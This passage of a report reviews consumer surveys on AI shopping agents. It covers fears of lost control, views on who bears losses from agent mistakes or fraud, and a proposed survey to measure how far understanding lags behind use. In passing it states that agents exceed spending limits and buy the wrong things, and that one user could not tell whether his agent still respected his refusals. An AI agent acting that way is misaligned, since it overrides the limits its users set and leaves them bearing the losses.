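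Some surveys can't measure what people already knew because the researchers explained the subject first. Visa's *Earning consumer trust in the age of agentic commerce* reports on 1,600 people in each of the United States, Australia and New Zealand, all of whom watched a video about AI-assisted shopping. The video was a sensible way to make sure everyone was discussing the same thing.

### What people fear, and whom they would blame

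In the NMI survey, 57% of respondents worried about losing control of purchases, almost as many as feared overspending or a wrong purchase. Most would accept help with smaller steps, such as inserting discount codes (63%) or filling in their shipping address (58%), but 76% were uncomfortable with AI completing a purchase.

NMI, which sells payment technology, concludes from the survey that payment systems must carry more information about what a customer has authorised. It doesn't explain how it chose its respondents or exactly when it questioned them, so the size of each figure is uncertain, but other surveys show a similar reluctance. In January, Gartner asked 322 US consumers about letting AI make purchase decisions, and no more than 11% were willing, even for low-stakes goods such as household supplies.

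Survey questions about people's fears don't measure what they know about agents. A parent who worries about overspending may have read about an agent that broke its limit, or may just distrust computers with money. Questions about access have the same weakness. SEON found that 34% of people would share their calendar with an agent and 15% their financial information, while 43% lacked confidence in judging whether an agent's request was legitimate. These answers measure comfort and confidence, and a confident person can still be wrong about what an agent can read. Participants in Wu and colleagues' study often shared data because they wrongly believed that a task needed it.

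Researchers have asked about responsibility more often, but they have usually asked who should bear it. In NMI's survey, where respondents could evidently choose more than one answer, 62% would blame the AI provider if AI bought something before they were ready, 34% the retailer and 24% the payments provider. According to Chain Store Age, 50.8% of respondents to a Riskified survey held the AI platform responsible for unauthorised or mistaken purchases, and 18.7% accepted responsibility themselves.

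American practice is less generous, since a household would probably bear the loss if its agent overspent with a debit card. The 62% may understand the rules, since somebody could know them and still think the provider is to blame. Forrester's *Consumers Aren’t Ready To Delegate Payments To AI Agents* found that consumers weren't confident that anybody would protect them, which suggests that they are realistic in this respect.

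SEON asked who should be responsible for a fraudulent transaction, which is different from an agent's mistake. Of the 885 people who gave an opinion, 65% chose the company behind the agent and only 10% chose their bank or card provider. Yet when a criminal has stolen the payment details, US law gives people their strongest protection against the bank or card company. Some respondents may have been saying what they thought was fair, but a family that doesn't know about this protection could spend weeks arguing with the wrong company.

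### Uninformed or sensibly cautious?

Some evidence suggests that public attitudes to AI rest on little knowledge. Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026) reports that more than a quarter of the 1,501 US adults polled in May had acted on an AI answer in the previous week without checking it. Distrust is also strongest among people with no experience of AI. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, found that 80% of people who use AI daily in their personal lives had at least some trust in its information, compared with 20% of those who never use it. NORC suggests that familiarity builds confidence.

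But people who already trust AI are more likely to start using it, so the comparison can't show that experience changed anyone's mind. NORC asked about trust in information, which takes less trust than handing over a credit card. And a quarter of people acting on an unchecked answer isn't alarming if most of the answers were to low-stakes questions such as cooking times.

Several findings suggest that the caution is reasonable. Pew asked people who don't use chatbots for their major reasons, and 60% said they weren't interested, 54% were concerned about their personal information and 45% didn't trust the accuracy. Only 29% said they didn't know how to use one. Some doubts also come from experience. Among consumers who had used AI for a recent purchase, Gartner found that 54% had to double-check everything it told them and 62% said its information had wasted their time.

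People are also more open to AI for some tasks than for others. American Express found this with groceries and appliances, and it seems to hold outside shopping. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) found that Americans were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to AI deciding on insurance claims, and that they generally wanted a person to check the AI's work. These distinctions suggest that people don't reject AI simply because it is unfamiliar.

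General unease about AI is weaker evidence for either view. In June, 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026). Concern grew while people were hearing more about AI, which counts against the idea that it will fade as they learn more. However, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs, and someone worried about their job may have no opinion about shopping agents.

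People's caution about spending seems justified, even if many couldn't explain the rules behind it. Agents exceed limits and buy the wrong things, and users often bear the loss. Caution about data may be less well directed. People in SEON's survey guarded their financial information most closely, but for the grocery household, the risk from access to the mailbox is harder to limit.

These averages also mainly describe people who have never used an agent, and whose caution protects them by keeping them away from agents. It matters far more what the minority who do delegate understand. Of the personal-agent users in Salesforce's survey, 36% had set up a separate credit card for the agent, and only 9% gave it unlimited access to their finances. But someone who sets up a separate card may still not know what else the agent can access. Even one of the software practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues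 interviewed couldn't tell whether his agent was still respecting his refusals.

### A survey that could measure the lag

To find out, researchers would need to ask the same people about all four kinds of understanding, with right and wrong answers where these exist. The questions might look like this:

| What it measures | Question | How to use the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Having heard of agents | "How much have you heard about software that can buy things or send messages for you without asking each time?" | Ask half the sample about "AI agents" instead, to see what the term adds |
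| Using one | "In the past 30 days, has an AI system bought something or sent a message for you that you hadn't approved individually? Can it still do so?" | Count people whose permission is still active, and ask about ordinary subscriptions separately |
| Knowing what it can access | "An agent may read all mail in your mailbox but not send any. Can it see a bank statement sent there? Can it see a password-reset link? Can it reply to a shop?" | The right answers are yes, yes and no |
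| Knowing about one's own agent | "Which of your accounts can your agent use, and what can it do in each?" | Ask volunteers to compare their answers with the settings page |
| Knowing who pays for a mistake | "You told your agent to spend at most $80, and it spent $480 with your debit card. Who would probably bear the loss today?" | Lawyers in each country decide the right answer, and a separate question asks who should pay |
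| Knowing who pays for fraud | "A criminal steals your card details and spends $480. Who would probably bear the loss today?" | Compare with the answer about a mistake |

Each knowledge question should include a "not sure" option. Otherwise, one person in eight could get all three access questions right by guessing. Asking about an invented product in the first part would also help, because some people claim to have heard of every product they are asked about.

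The lag could then have a definition. Let U be the share of adults who have given an agent standing authority, and K the share who have done so and also answer the questions about access and losses correctly:

gap = U − K

The gap is the share of adults who rely on an agent without understanding it. The lag is the time between use (U) and understanding (K) reaching the same level. For example, if U reached 10% in October 2026 and K reached 10% in April 2028, understanding would be 18 months behind use. A campaign that only made more people aware of agents wouldn't reduce the gap, nor would caution among people who don't use them.

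The sample would have to be large. If one adult in ten has an active agent, a survey of 1,000 adults would include only about 100 users, and a result of 50% among them would have a margin of error of about 10 points. A survey of Pew's size would include about 500 users and reduce the margin to between four and five points. Researchers could instead recruit extra agent users, as long as they weighted the results to match the population.

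Repeating the survey every six months with the same wording would avoid the breaks in Pew's series on AI and chatbots. However, the correct answers may have to change if the law does. If Congress made providers pay for their agents' mistakes, respondents who already expected the AI company to pay would become correct without having learned anything.
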